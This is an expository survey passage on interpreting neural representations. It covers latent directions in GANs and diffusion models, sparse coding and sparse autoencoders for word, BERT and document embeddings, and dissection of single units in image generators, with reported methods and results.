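All three methods produce numbered directions, and somebody has to look at the pictures to name each direction. Härkönen and colleagues built a program with sliders for doing this, and Shen and Zhou built a similar one. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021), Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues point out that researchers had named only a handful of GANSpace's directions. Schwettmann's team collected descriptions first and then worked out the separate concepts. They used a BigGAN trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene, not PG-GAN.

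Random directions change too many things at once to describe easily. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore looked for directions that change the output of one chosen layer as little as possible for a step of fixed length. They repeated this for several layers and kept the directions for different layers perpendicular, to get changes at different levels of detail. They made 20 directions for each of 64 random codes, or 1,280 in all, and applied every direction to pictures of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (an outdoor market). Online workers described how the pictures changed. A typical description includes added snow, an electric blue sky and eerie dark clouds.

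The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 occurred more than once. To find a direction for each word, Schwettmann and colleagues assume that a described direction is roughly the sum of the directions for its words:

$$d(\text{tall red building}) \approx d(\text{tall}) + d(\text{red}) + d(\text{building})$$

Let *D* be the matrix of described directions, one per row, and let *W* have a 1 wherever a description contains a given word and a 0 elsewhere. The word directions *E* are then the solution of a regression with a penalty on their length:

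$$E = (W^\top W + \lambda I)^{-1} W^\top D$$

with $\lambda = 100$. If a word occurred in 20 descriptions and never together with another word, its direction would be the average of those 20, shrunk to a sixth of its length (20 divided by 120). When words do occur together, the regression divides the change between them. "Snow" and "cold" can get different directions if some workers used one word without the other, but they would get the same direction if the two always appeared together.

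The sum is a simplification, and Schwettmann and colleagues note that "red" means a different colour in red hair than in red brick. But they report that the directions for single words work across different kinds of scene and can be combined. The kind of scene does affect which words people use, as 44% of the terms that occurred more than once appeared for only one of the four scenes.

Schwettmann and colleagues also compared their directions with GANSpace's and with random ones, using 6,000 descriptions of each type. People used 3,156 different words to describe Schwettmann and colleagues' directions, 2,975 for GANSpace's and 2,316 for random ones. Measured with a language model, agreement in meaning between people who described the same change was 0.393 for Schwettmann and colleagues' directions, 0.375 for random ones and 0.343 for GANSpace's. People agreed less about GANSpace's directions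 than about random ones, so they don't necessarily find high-variance directions easy to describe. On a measure that counts shared words and phrases, agreement was highest for random directions and lowest for Schwettmann and colleagues'.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. They have no single code that determines the whole picture, so researchers who want to reuse these methods must first choose which vectors to analyse.

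*LatentGandr* (2026), by Li, Li and colleagues, replaces the single set of principal components for a GAN's whole latent space with a separate set for each neighbourhood, because a straight axis fits a curved space only locally. For a StyleGAN2 model of wild animals, six local components described the codes more accurately than eight global ones. But when 15 participants tried to recreate given pictures, they were about as accurate with the local components as with the global ones, and took longer. They found it hard to tell what the controls did in either version, especially when one control changed several features. Li and colleagues leave diffusion models for future work.

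*SliderSpace* (2025) finds directions for diffusion models. It generates many pictures for a prompt and computes an embedding of each with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. It then runs PCA on these embeddings to get the directions, and trains a small add-on to the generator for each one. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses SliderSpace where earlier experiments of the same kind used GANSpace, because many GANSpace directions remain entangled. SliderSpace also works with FLUX, a diffusion model whose pictures are more realistic and varied than StyleGAN's.

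Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, object that SliderSpace sorts the pictures by CLIP's idea of similarity and not the generator's own. Their method finds directions in the embedding of a single word of the prompt, such as "elf". They generate 10,000 pictures from the same prompt, take two of them, add noise to one and have the model estimate the clean picture. Then they calculate how the word's embedding would have to change to bring this estimate closer to the other picture. If *f* is the estimate, $z_j$ the other picture in the model's compressed format and *J* the matrix of derivatives of *f* with respect to the embedding, the gradient is

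$$g = 2J^\top(f - z_j)$$

If the embedding can't influence a difference between the pictures, multiplying by $J^\top$ removes it. Skierś and colleagues collect 10,000 such gradients and decompose them with PCA or a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each gradient as a sum of a few learned directions.

The first test used a small diffusion model that draws simple shapes. Squares varied only in colour, triangles in colour and size, and circles in colour, size and position, so the researchers knew which directions mattered. The space that PCA recovered covered 94% to 97% of the true one. But for circles it had eight dimensions instead of six, and about a quarter of it lay outside the true space. These figures don't measure whether PCA separated the concepts, because they would stay the same if the axes were rotated within the recovered space so that each one mixed colour with size.

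In SDXL, a large diffusion model, a step along a discovered direction changed the picture about three times as much as a random step of the same length, by a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity. A vision-language model compared 300 pairs of pictures for each of three methods and rated how much each aspect had changed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The intended aspect of the subject scored 4.76 and the background 1.87 with PCA, 4.79 and 1.61 with the sparse autoencoder, and 4.67 and 1.65 with SliderSpace. All three methods mainly change the subject, and their scores differ little.

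These directions belong to one word in one prompt, so a new subject needs a new search, whereas PG-GAN's age direction applies to every face the generator can make. Changing one word's embedding can also affect how the model draws the others. Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that some directions from both PCA and the sparse autoencoder have no clear interpretation.

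## Writing each vector as a few parts from a large dictionary

Rotating 300-dimensional word vectors gives at most 300 axes, and every word has a value on each of them. Sparse coding instead describes each vector as a sum of a few elements from a dictionary that can have thousands. It learns this dictionary from the vectors without labels. If a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, a method like this might recover them.

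Suppose word vectors had only two numbers but the vocabulary had three themes: cars at (1, 0), food at (−0.5, 0.87) and music at (−0.5, −0.87). A dictionary can have an element for each theme, but because the three elements add up to zero, each vector then has more than one description. A word about cars and food has the vector (0.5, 0.87), which is one part cars and one part food, but also two parts cars, two parts food and one part music, or minus one part music. The description with the smallest total, ignoring signs, is minus one part music. If negative amounts are also ruled out, it is cars plus food. Many versions of sparse coding therefore allow only positive amounts. A word equally about all three themes would be at zero, and no method could tell which themes it had, so the approach depends on each word having few themes.

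### Sparse codes for word vectors

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* learns the dictionary and the codes together. Let $x_i$ be the vector of word *i*, *D* a matrix with one dictionary element per column, and $a_i$ the word's code, which lists how much of each element it contains. The method minimises

$$\sum_i \left( \lVert x_i - D a_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a_i \rVert_1 \right) + \tau \lVert D \rVert^2$$

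The first term makes the elements add up to roughly the original vector. The second penalizes the sum of the absolute values in the code. The third keeps the elements short, since longer elements would allow smaller values in the code and so avoid the penalty.

The penalty sets the amounts of weak elements to exactly zero, but it also makes the amounts of strong ones too small. For a single element of length 1 whose dot product with a word's vector is a positive number *c*, the best amount is $c - \lambda/2$ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a dot product of 1 gives an amount of 0.75, and a dot product of 0.2 gives 0.

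For word2vec, the method turned 300 numbers per word into 3,000, of which 92% were zero. About 240 values per word were still non-zero, so the description was hardly shorter than before. Li and Hao (2019) criticize this in *Sparse Lifting of Dense Vectors* and propose a stricter code of 1,000 zeros and ones, with about 20 ones per word. They choose the codes so that the number of ones two words share reflects the dot product of their original vectors.

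The longer codes worked slightly better than the original vectors as input to other programs. Over seven tasks, mostly text classification, the average score rose from 78.0 to 79.4 for word2vec and from 76.2 to 79.4 for GloVe. Unlike the named axes of Mathew and colleagues, a sparse code is not a linear function of the original vector. An element stays at zero until the word's vector points far enough towards it, so a linear classifier can draw boundaries that it could not draw with the original vectors. A version that allowed only positive amounts and then replaced every non-zero value with 1 scored 79.8 for word2vec, so for these tasks, knowing which elements a word uses is about as useful as also knowing the amounts.

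In a word intrusion test, three judges were right 71% of the time on the sparse axes and 57% on the original ones. The test covered only the 25 axes with the highest variance in each of four embeddings, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of others.

### SPINE

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, use a sparse autoencoder instead. It converts a vector *x* into a code *z* and then tries to rebuild the vector from the code:

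$$z = f(xW_e + b_e) \qquad \tilde{x} = zW_o + b_o$$

The code has 1,000 numbers, and the function *f* replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Each row of $W_o$ acts as a dictionary element. With *N* words in the vocabulary, training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_h \max(0,\rho_h-0.15)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_x\sum_h z_h(1-z_h)$$

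The first loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises any unit *h* whose average value over the vocabulary, $\rho_h$, exceeds 0.15. It alone would allow a unit to be 0.15 for every word, which is not sparse. The third loss penalises such a unit, because it is zero only when each value is 0 or 1. A unit at 0.15 for every word has a third loss of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.13, while a unit at 1 for 15% of the words and 0 for the rest has the same average but a third loss of zero. Adding the third loss made the word2vec codes 67% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

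Subramanian and colleagues ran the word intrusion test with paid online workers on 300 randomly chosen axes of each kind. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Intruder found | word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| Sparse coding, 1,000 elements | 41.8% | 28.2% |
| SPINE, 1,000 units | 74.8% | 68.4% |

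The original coordinates are barely better than chance. The top words on the word2vec coordinate with the highest value for "mathematics" include "leukemia", "enterprises" and "wingspan". Among SPINE's strongest units for "mathematics", one has top words such as "algebra" and "exam", another has "theorem" and "equations", and a third has "doctorate" and "professor". For "remote", one unit has "villages" and "huts" and another has "button" and "click", so SPINE separates remote places from remote controls.

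Part of the gap between SPINE and sparse coding may come from how they were tuned rather than from the methods themselves. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of how well an axis's top words go together, which is close to what the intrusion test measures. They took most of the settings for sparse coding from its inventors, who had chosen them to do well on word similarity.

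All three judges also agreed on only 48% of the questions. If each axis had either a theme that everyone recognised or no theme at all, a score of 74.8% would mean that about 69% of the axes had a theme, and all three judges would agree on about 70% of the questions. The lower agreement means that on many axes, some people saw the theme and others missed it.

SPINE's codes capture word similarity less well than the original vectors. The rank correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 68.4 to 62.8, where 100 is a perfect match. On six classification tasks with word2vec, SPINE raised accuracy on three and lowered it on the other three. For example, accuracy rose from 88.4% to 92.4% on classifying question types and fell from 78.1% to 75.4% on identifying the structure of noun phrases.

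Codes with 2,000 or more units were easier to interpret but did much worse on these tasks, and a code with 500 units was harder to interpret. Subramanian and colleagues describe the extreme case, where every word has its own unit. Each axis would then have a perfectly clear meaning, but the codes would no longer show that "car" is more like "truck" than like "noodle".

Templeton uses the vectors of 3,000 actual words as the dictionary, together with the grammatical vectors described earlier, so there is no need to guess what an element means. The code for "carbon" includes 0.79 "nitrogen", 0.3 "fossil", 0.13 "wood" and 0.073 "greenhouse". With about 20 non-zero values per word, a simple classifier judged film reviews slightly better than it did with the original vectors (86.5% compared with 85.4%) and classified questions about as well.

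Analogies suffered badly, for two reasons that Templeton's figures make it possible to separate:

| Non-zero values per word | Analogies solved with the codes | Analogies solved with vectors rebuilt from the codes |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 50% | 83% |
| 20 | 20% | 33% |

The original vectors solved 88%. With 127 values, the rebuilt vectors did almost as well, so the codes contain most of the information. Comparing the codes directly gave poor results, because two words with nearly the same meaning can use different neighbouring words in their codes, and their offsets then no longer match. With 20 values, much of the information is lost.

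An element named after a word can also mean something else. The element "shall" apparently measures formal, old-fashioned language, since its top words include "henceforth", "herein" and "thereof". This helps explain why it counted strongly in favour of a film review.

### The senses of an ambiguous word

A static embedding has one vector for "tie", although the word can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

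$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie}_1} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie}_2} + \cdots \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of times sense *i* occurs in the text. If 70% of the uses of "tie" are about clothing and 30% about sport, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

The argument models each passage of text as having a topic, represented by a random vector *c*. The probability that a word *w* appears in the passage is proportional to $e^{c \cdot v_w}$, so words whose vectors point towards *c* are more likely. Arora and colleagues prove that, in this model, averaging the vectors of the words around *w* over all its occurrences, then multiplying by a matrix that is the same for every word, gives approximately the vector of *w*. A word's vector is therefore approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. If 70% of the occurrences are about clothing and 30% are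 about sport, the overall average is 0.7 times the average for clothing plus 0.3 times the average for sport, and multiplying by a matrix preserves this sum.

Real vectors fit this prediction well. Arora and colleagues estimated the matrix from two-thirds of the words, then used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the rest from the words around them. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and real vectors was about 0.95, compared with 0.58 without the matrix.

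The weights are probably less exact than the formula suggests. Levy and Goldberg's result implies that training pushes word2vec's dot products toward logarithms, and the logarithm of an average generally differs from the average of the logarithms. Suppose "goalless" is 20 times as common as chance near the sporting sense of "tie" and exactly as common as chance near the clothing sense. Near "tie" as a whole, it is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 times as common as chance. The logarithm of 6.7 is 1.9, but the weighted sum of the two senses' logarithms is only 0.9. The rarer sense would thus affect the word's vector more than its share of the uses suggests, which should make it easier to find.

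To test the sum directly, Arora and colleagues created artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one new word throughout Wikipedia, and learned a vector for the new word. With ten pairs, GloVe's vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted sums. A similar test on word2vec gave cosines between 0.86 and 0.92. When they merged about 90% of the vocabulary, the cosine for GloVe was still 0.77.

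The real senses of a word are often related, unlike the words in a random pair. For real words, Arora and colleagues computed a vector for each sense from its dictionary definition and example sentences, then measured how close the word's own vector was to a combination of them. The average cosine was 0.73 for word2vec. With three senses in 300 dimensions, a random vector would reach about 0.1.

Knowing that a vector is a sum doesn't reveal its parts, because one can split a vector in infinitely many ways. Sparse coding narrows the choice by making different words share elements. The clothing sense of "tie" should use the same element as "shoe" and "jacket". Arora and colleagues learned about 2,000 elements, which they call atoms of discourse, and allowed at most five per word. For "tie" and "spring", the nearest words to the five elements include:

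| tie | spring |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The results are impressive for a method that receives only one vector per word, but they don't separate the senses cleanly. The sporting sense of "tie" takes up two elements, and the element for opera singers is a mistake. Arora and colleagues note that the last element or two are often wrong. Allowing more than five elements per word would make this worse, because a vector of fixed length can contain only a few large parts, and the small ones are hard to tell from noise. About 100 of the 2,000 elements had no recognisable meaning, and 2,000 is far fewer than the number of senses in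 an ordinary dictionary.

Arora and colleagues designed a test called the police lineup to compare the method with people. It covers 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses, each described by eight related words. One sense of "bat", for example, is described by words including "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave". The program or person is given a word and 20 such descriptions, some of which belong to other words, and has to pick the right ones. When the program picked four, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Random choices would be correct 17.5% of the time and find 20% of the senses. The researchers judge the program to be about as good as graduate students who were not native speakers but had used English for seven to ten years. Because the elements alone are too coarse, the program also compared each description with the word's ordinary vector, so its success is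 not due only to the elements.

### A dictionary for BERT

BERT already gives "tie" a different vector in each sentence, and those vectors often cluster by sense. But each vector also reflects the grammar and the rest of the sentence, and a dictionary might separate these parts. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) learned a single dictionary for all the layers of the smaller BERT, whose entries could be added but not subtracted. One dictionary can work for every layer because each layer adds its changes to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Training gave less weight to frequent words so that "the" and "a" wouldn't dominate.

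Yun and colleagues averaged each element's 1,000 largest values at each layer to find where in the network it matters. The averages changed smoothly from layer to layer. Some elements were strongest in the early layers and faded slowly, while others built up gradually and peaked late.

The early elements mostly relate to the meaning of a single word. One of them responds to "left". At BERT's input, its highest values occur in phrases such as "left wing" and "left hand" as well as other uses, but by layer 4 they all occur where "left" is a verb. Yun and colleagues tested this on the Brown corpus, a collection of texts with hand-labelled parts of speech. A classifier that used only this element's value at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model trained further to label parts of speech. This is a strong result for a single number, but it covers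 only one chosen word, and the classifier only had to recognise that word, while the BERT model has to label every word.

The element separates grammatical roles better than meanings. Yun and colleagues define it as "leaving, exiting", but their list of its strongest examples includes a man who "left everything to his son" and a government that "had left thousands unemployed". Their element for "light" as something that makes things visible also activates on "light" in descriptions of a light-brown car and light horsemen. These elements may correspond more to a particular word in a particular role than to one dictionary sense.

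In the middle of the network, elements respond to patterns that span several words. For each of these elements, Yun and colleagues checked how many of its 200 strongest examples matched the pattern they had identified:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measurement converted in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| An institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39.0% | 63.0% |
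| A list of nouns | 8.0% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| A US city followed by its state | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 77.5% |
| African names | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Few people would have thought to train a probe for converted measurements. But the percentages describe only the examples that activate the element most strongly, so they don't show how often the pattern occurs without activating the element or what the element's weaker values mean.

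Yun and colleagues also edited sentences to see what an element responds to. One element seemed to detect several adjectives in a row, as in a review that calls an album's songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". Its value was 9.5 for the original sentence and 9.2 with other enthusiastic adjectives. It fell to 8.2 with negative adjectives and to 6.2 with neutral ones such as "smooth" and "electronic". A random sentence gave 0. The versions with four adjectives scored differently despite sharing a grammatical pattern, so the element evidently also responds to emotional language or the style of reviews.

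The most abstract elements, also from the later layers, depend on longer stretches of text. One responds to repetition, whatever the repeated words are, and another to the opening of a biography. Yun and colleagues found which words mattered by repeatedly hiding random words in a passage and fitting a linear model that predicts the element's value from the words still visible. For the biography element, the person's name, birth date, career and family relations all mattered. Yun and colleagues had to read examples to tell these abstract elements from those for shorter patterns, because no measurement separates them.

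### Embeddings of whole texts

Search engines often represent an entire document as one vector, which has to combine everything the document is about. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to OpenAI's embeddings of 272,000 abstracts in astronomy and 153,000 in computer science. Their autoencoder keeps the *k* largest values in each code and sets the others to zero, instead of penalizing the size of the values, which would understate the strong elements. The smallest version has 3,072 elements and keeps 16 per abstract, and the largest of the three they focus on has 9,216 and keeps 64.

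The dictionary had thousands of elements, too many to label by hand, so language models labeled them. One model was given the five abstracts with the highest values on an element, along with some on which it was zero, and wrote a label. A second model used the label to predict whether the element would be active for other abstracts. Across versions of the autoencoder, the median correlation between the second model's confidence and whether the element was active was 0.85 to 0.98 in astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 in computer science. However, the second model judged three active and three inactive abstracts per element, and a label that is too broad can still pass this test because a random inactive abstract is usually about an unrelated topic.

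O'Neill and colleagues also found that an element in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, so the number of concepts in the embeddings depends on the dictionary's size. Within one dictionary, some elements form families, in which a general element is active with each of several specific ones, but the specific ones are rarely active with each other.

The researchers edited a search by setting one element of the query's code to zero and raising another that the query did not contain. A language model then compared the old and new search results and picked, from five options, the concept that the edit had given more or less weight. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the model's accuracy was about 20% higher than when another language model had rewritten the query in words. The researchers used only elements with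 very reliable labels, so a typical element would probably do worse.

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, measured what such a code loses. They trained autoencoders on embeddings of 8.8 million passages and half a million search queries, with 32 times as many elements as the embeddings have dimensions. In their version of the intrusion test, a language model had to find the one passage out of ten that did not activate a given element. They also rebuilt the embeddings from the codes and ran searches with the rebuilt embeddings. Each query scores 1 if the first correct passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on down to tenth place, and the search score is the average over queries.

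| Active elements per text | Intruder found | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 85.9% | 0.328 |
| 48 | 82.9% | 0.338 |
| 64 | 80.8% | 0.347 |
| 128 | 76.4% | 0.371 |
| Original embedding | | 0.411 |

Using more elements in a code preserves the search results better but makes each element harder to interpret. Even with 128 elements, the rebuilt embeddings lose a tenth of the original score. The code is therefore missing some of the information the search uses, and an explanation based on the elements leaves that information out.

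The labels are still informative about a single text. Given the descriptions of a passage's active elements, people picked the right passage out of ten 94.3% of the time. The other nine were random, so recognising the topic would usually have been enough. Park and colleagues gave less weight to elements that are active in many passages, because these tend to be abstract and hard to interpret.

PG-GAN's latent codes contain no structure that a dictionary could capture, for the same reason that ICA fails on them. For image generators, a sparse autoencoder must be trained on vectors that the network has computed, such as the gradients that Skierś and colleagues took from a diffusion model.

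### Do the elements belong to the model?

A dictionary that reconstructs a model's vectors from interpretable parts may not contain the parts the model uses. If it does, learning the dictionary again from a different random start should give the same parts.

Arora and colleagues tried this with word vectors and found that a large fraction of the elements in one dictionary had a very close match in the other. They used this overlap to choose the dictionary size. With about 2,000 elements in each, combining two dictionaries and merging the duplicates gave one of about the same size.

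In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose got a much less reassuring result when they trained autoencoders on the same vectors from Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, and varied only the random starting point. Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 elements appeared in both runs. Autoencoders with a penalty on the size of the code were more consistent than those that keep the *k* largest values, the type O'Neill and colleagues used. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the elements are a useful way to divide up a model's vectors, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

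The 70% without a match may still be meaningful. Because elements split as a dictionary grows, one run might have a single element for galaxies while another has separate elements for spiral and elliptical galaxies, and both descriptions would be correct. This splitting may also explain why Arora and colleagues' much smaller dictionary was more stable. Whether a single run has an element for a concept is therefore only weak evidence about whether the model represents the concept as a unit.

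A more direct test is to change an element and observe the model's behaviour. The search experiment is a weak version of this test, because search results depend on the cosine between the query and each document, so adding any vector to the query brings up documents that lie in that direction. The experiment confirms that the labels fit the elements, but it does not show that OpenAI's network used those elements to compute the embedding. Yun and colleagues changed BERT's input and observed how the elements responded, which shows what activates an element but not whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

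## Single units that carry one concept

Dictionary elements and principal components are directions that researchers have to compute from a network's vectors. Researchers have also found concepts in single units. In an image network, a unit is usually one channel, a grid with one value for each region of the picture. In a PG-GAN that generates images of churches, some channels have high values wherever a tree will appear. The coordinates of PG-GAN's latent code don't match objects in this way, because of the step that comes after them.

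### Why a unit's own axis can be special

The latent code's axes are arbitrary because the code is multiplied directly by a matrix, which can undo any rotation of the code. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) point out in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that axes inside a network are also arbitrary wherever one matrix directly follows another.

Most networks, however, apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately between one matrix and the next. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so a later layer can no longer simply undo the rotation. (PG-GAN's own function shrinks negative values to a fifth instead of removing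 them, which breaks the symmetry too.)

ReLU also encourages training to align concepts with units. Suppose two units carry the amounts of tree and door in a region, *t* and *d*. Neither amount is ever negative, so ReLU passes both on unchanged. If the units instead carried (*t* + *d*)/1.41 and (*t* − *d*)/1.41, ReLU would set the second value to zero wherever there was more door than tree, and later layers could not recover the two amounts. A network can avoid this loss by adding a constant before the ReLU, so ReLU does not force concepts to align with units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls unit axes favored in this way a privileged basis and notes that concepts often fail to align with them anyway.

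In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the alignment is real. They counted how many labelled visual concepts matched at least one of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet image classifier trained to recognise kinds of places. When they rotated the layer's vectors at random, the number of matched concepts fell by 80%, although the rotated vectors contain the same information. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. If most directions in the layer had a recognisable meaning, the rotation would have made no difference.

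Brown and colleagues rotated the layers of a trained classifier before the nonlinear function, froze them, and retrained the later layers. Retraining could not make up for the rotation, and errors rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights. But the axes that training finds are not unique. When they trained the same network from two different random starts, they could not match the units well between the two, even in very wide networks. A unit that matches trees in one PG-GAN may therefore have no counterpart in another.

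### Matching units with objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for such units in PG-GAN models that draw living rooms, kitchens, churches and other scenes. A separate network labels every pixel of a generated picture with the object it shows. The method enlarges the grid of unit *u* to the size of the picture, marks the pixels where it exceeds a threshold $t_{u,c}$, and compares the marked area with the area $s_c(x)$ that shows object *c* in picture *x*:

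$$\text{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\wedge s_c(x)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\vee s_c(x)\right|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the average area shared by the unit's active region and the object, divided by the average area that at least one of them covers. If a unit is active on 10% of the pixels, trees cover 20%, and the two share 8%, the IoU is 8/22, or 0.36. The threshold for counting a pixel as active is the one that makes the active region most informative about the object.

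One unit in the dining-room model had an overlap score of 0.34 with tables of many colours, shapes and viewpoints. If its active area was as large as the tables, about half of it lay on them. Bau and colleagues counted any score above 0.05 as a match, which is lenient, since two unrelated areas that each cover a tenth of the picture would score that much by chance. Their check with human judges is more reassuring. Online workers described the highlighted patches for all 512 units in one layer of the living-room model, and for 201 units at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of those units, and 149 of those labels were each accepted by most raters.

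The matches are concentrated in the middle of the network. In the living-room model, only two units in the first layer matched any object, and both matched the ceiling only weakly. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found the most varied matches in layer 5 of a kitchen model. Of that layer's 512 units, 19 matched objects, 41 parts of objects, six colours and one a material. They fixed each unit's threshold at its top 1% of values and required an overlap of at least 0.04, so these counts are not directly comparable with those from 2018.

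An object often has more than one matching unit. In the living-room model, 65 of the 512 units in layer 4 matched sofas. In the kitchen model, one unit could predict with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would have a large window. The generator also produced many large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units can evidently produce windows without it.

### Switching units off and on

A unit that overlaps with trees might only accompany them. To test whether units cause an object, Bau and colleagues changed their values and ran the rest of the generator. Switching a set of units *U* off means setting them to zero, which gives a picture $x_a$. Switching them on means setting them to their average value where the object appears, which gives a picture $x_i$. The causal effect on object *c* is

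$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

which measures how much more of the object appears with the units on than off. Because most objects depend on several units, a search gives each of the 512 units a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights to increase the effect, and keeps the 20 units with the largest weights.

For the church model, the 2020 study chose the 20 units in layer 4 that overlapped most with trees. Switching them off reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The generator had therefore represented parts of the building that the original picture did not show.

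In conference rooms, switching off the 20 units for people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects. Switching off the 20 units for tables or chairs only made them smaller or sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that, for the generator, some objects are optional and others are part of what defines the scene, as chairs define a conference room. A simpler possibility is that chairs depend on more than 20 units. The experiments used the same number of units for every object, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

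Units can also cause visible flaws. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures with the highest values for each unit in one layer and found 20 units associated with flaws, which took about ten minutes. In pictures where these units were highly active, switching them off improved a standard measure of distance to real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

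Whether switching on units adds an object depends on the location. Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 door units at one location at a time in the church model. On a building, a door usually appeared, with a size, angle and style that suited the wall, and this worked best where there was already a window. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. They found that the change, made in layer 4, grew in later layers until it peaked at layer 12, and that its effect was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The outcome therefore also depends on later layers, which combine the door units' values with the surroundings. How those layers suppress a door in the sky remained an open question.

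### Single channels in StyleGAN

StyleGAN2 uses *w* to compute a scaling factor for each channel in each layer. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) collects these factors into one vector, *s*. Each coordinate of *s* scales only one channel, unlike a coordinate of *w*, which influences every channel in a layer. For pictures of 1024 × 1024 pixels, *s* has 9,088 coordinates, of which 6,048 scale the channels that form the picture and 3,040 affect its conversion to colour.

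To compare the spaces, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and scored them with classifiers for CelebA's attributes. They then trained models to predict 31 attributes from the coordinates of *z*, *w* or *s*, using the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest for each attribute. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate matters for at most one attribute. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness measures how accurately the coordinates predict the attributes.

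| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| *w* | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| *s* | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The scores for *z* are low partly because its axes are arbitrary, so they don't show how well concepts separate along other directions in *z*. The higher scores of *s* compared with *w* are more informative, and they aren't only due to *s* having more numbers. In another comparison, on different pictures, Wu and colleagues tested a version of *w* that has a separate copy for each layer. That version has 9,216 numbers, slightly more than *s*, but it scored 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.64 for completeness, against 0.63 and 0.81 for *s*.

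Many channels affect only one part of the face. For 1,000 faces, Wu and colleagues calculated which pixels respond most to a small change in each channel and compared them with labelled regions such as hair or mouth. For 1,871 of the 6,048 channels, the same region responded most in the majority of faces. Over a third of these channels affect clothes and about a fifth affect hair. Four channels for the ear separately control features such as its shape, how much of it is visible, and whether it has an earring. Most of the 1,871 channels are in the middle layers, as the object units were in PG-GAN.

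Finding the channel for an attribute takes only 10 to 30 example faces, compared with the 20,000 that InterFaceGAN uses. The method selects channels whose values in the examples are far from the average for all faces and vary little between examples. With sets of 1,000 examples, Wu and colleagues found at least one suitable channel for 16 of 26 attributes, including smiling, lipstick and eyeglasses, although the one for earrings also affected gender. They found none for "young", but wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses each have their own channel, so a user can make a face look older without adding glasses. Projection in *w* could not achieve this.

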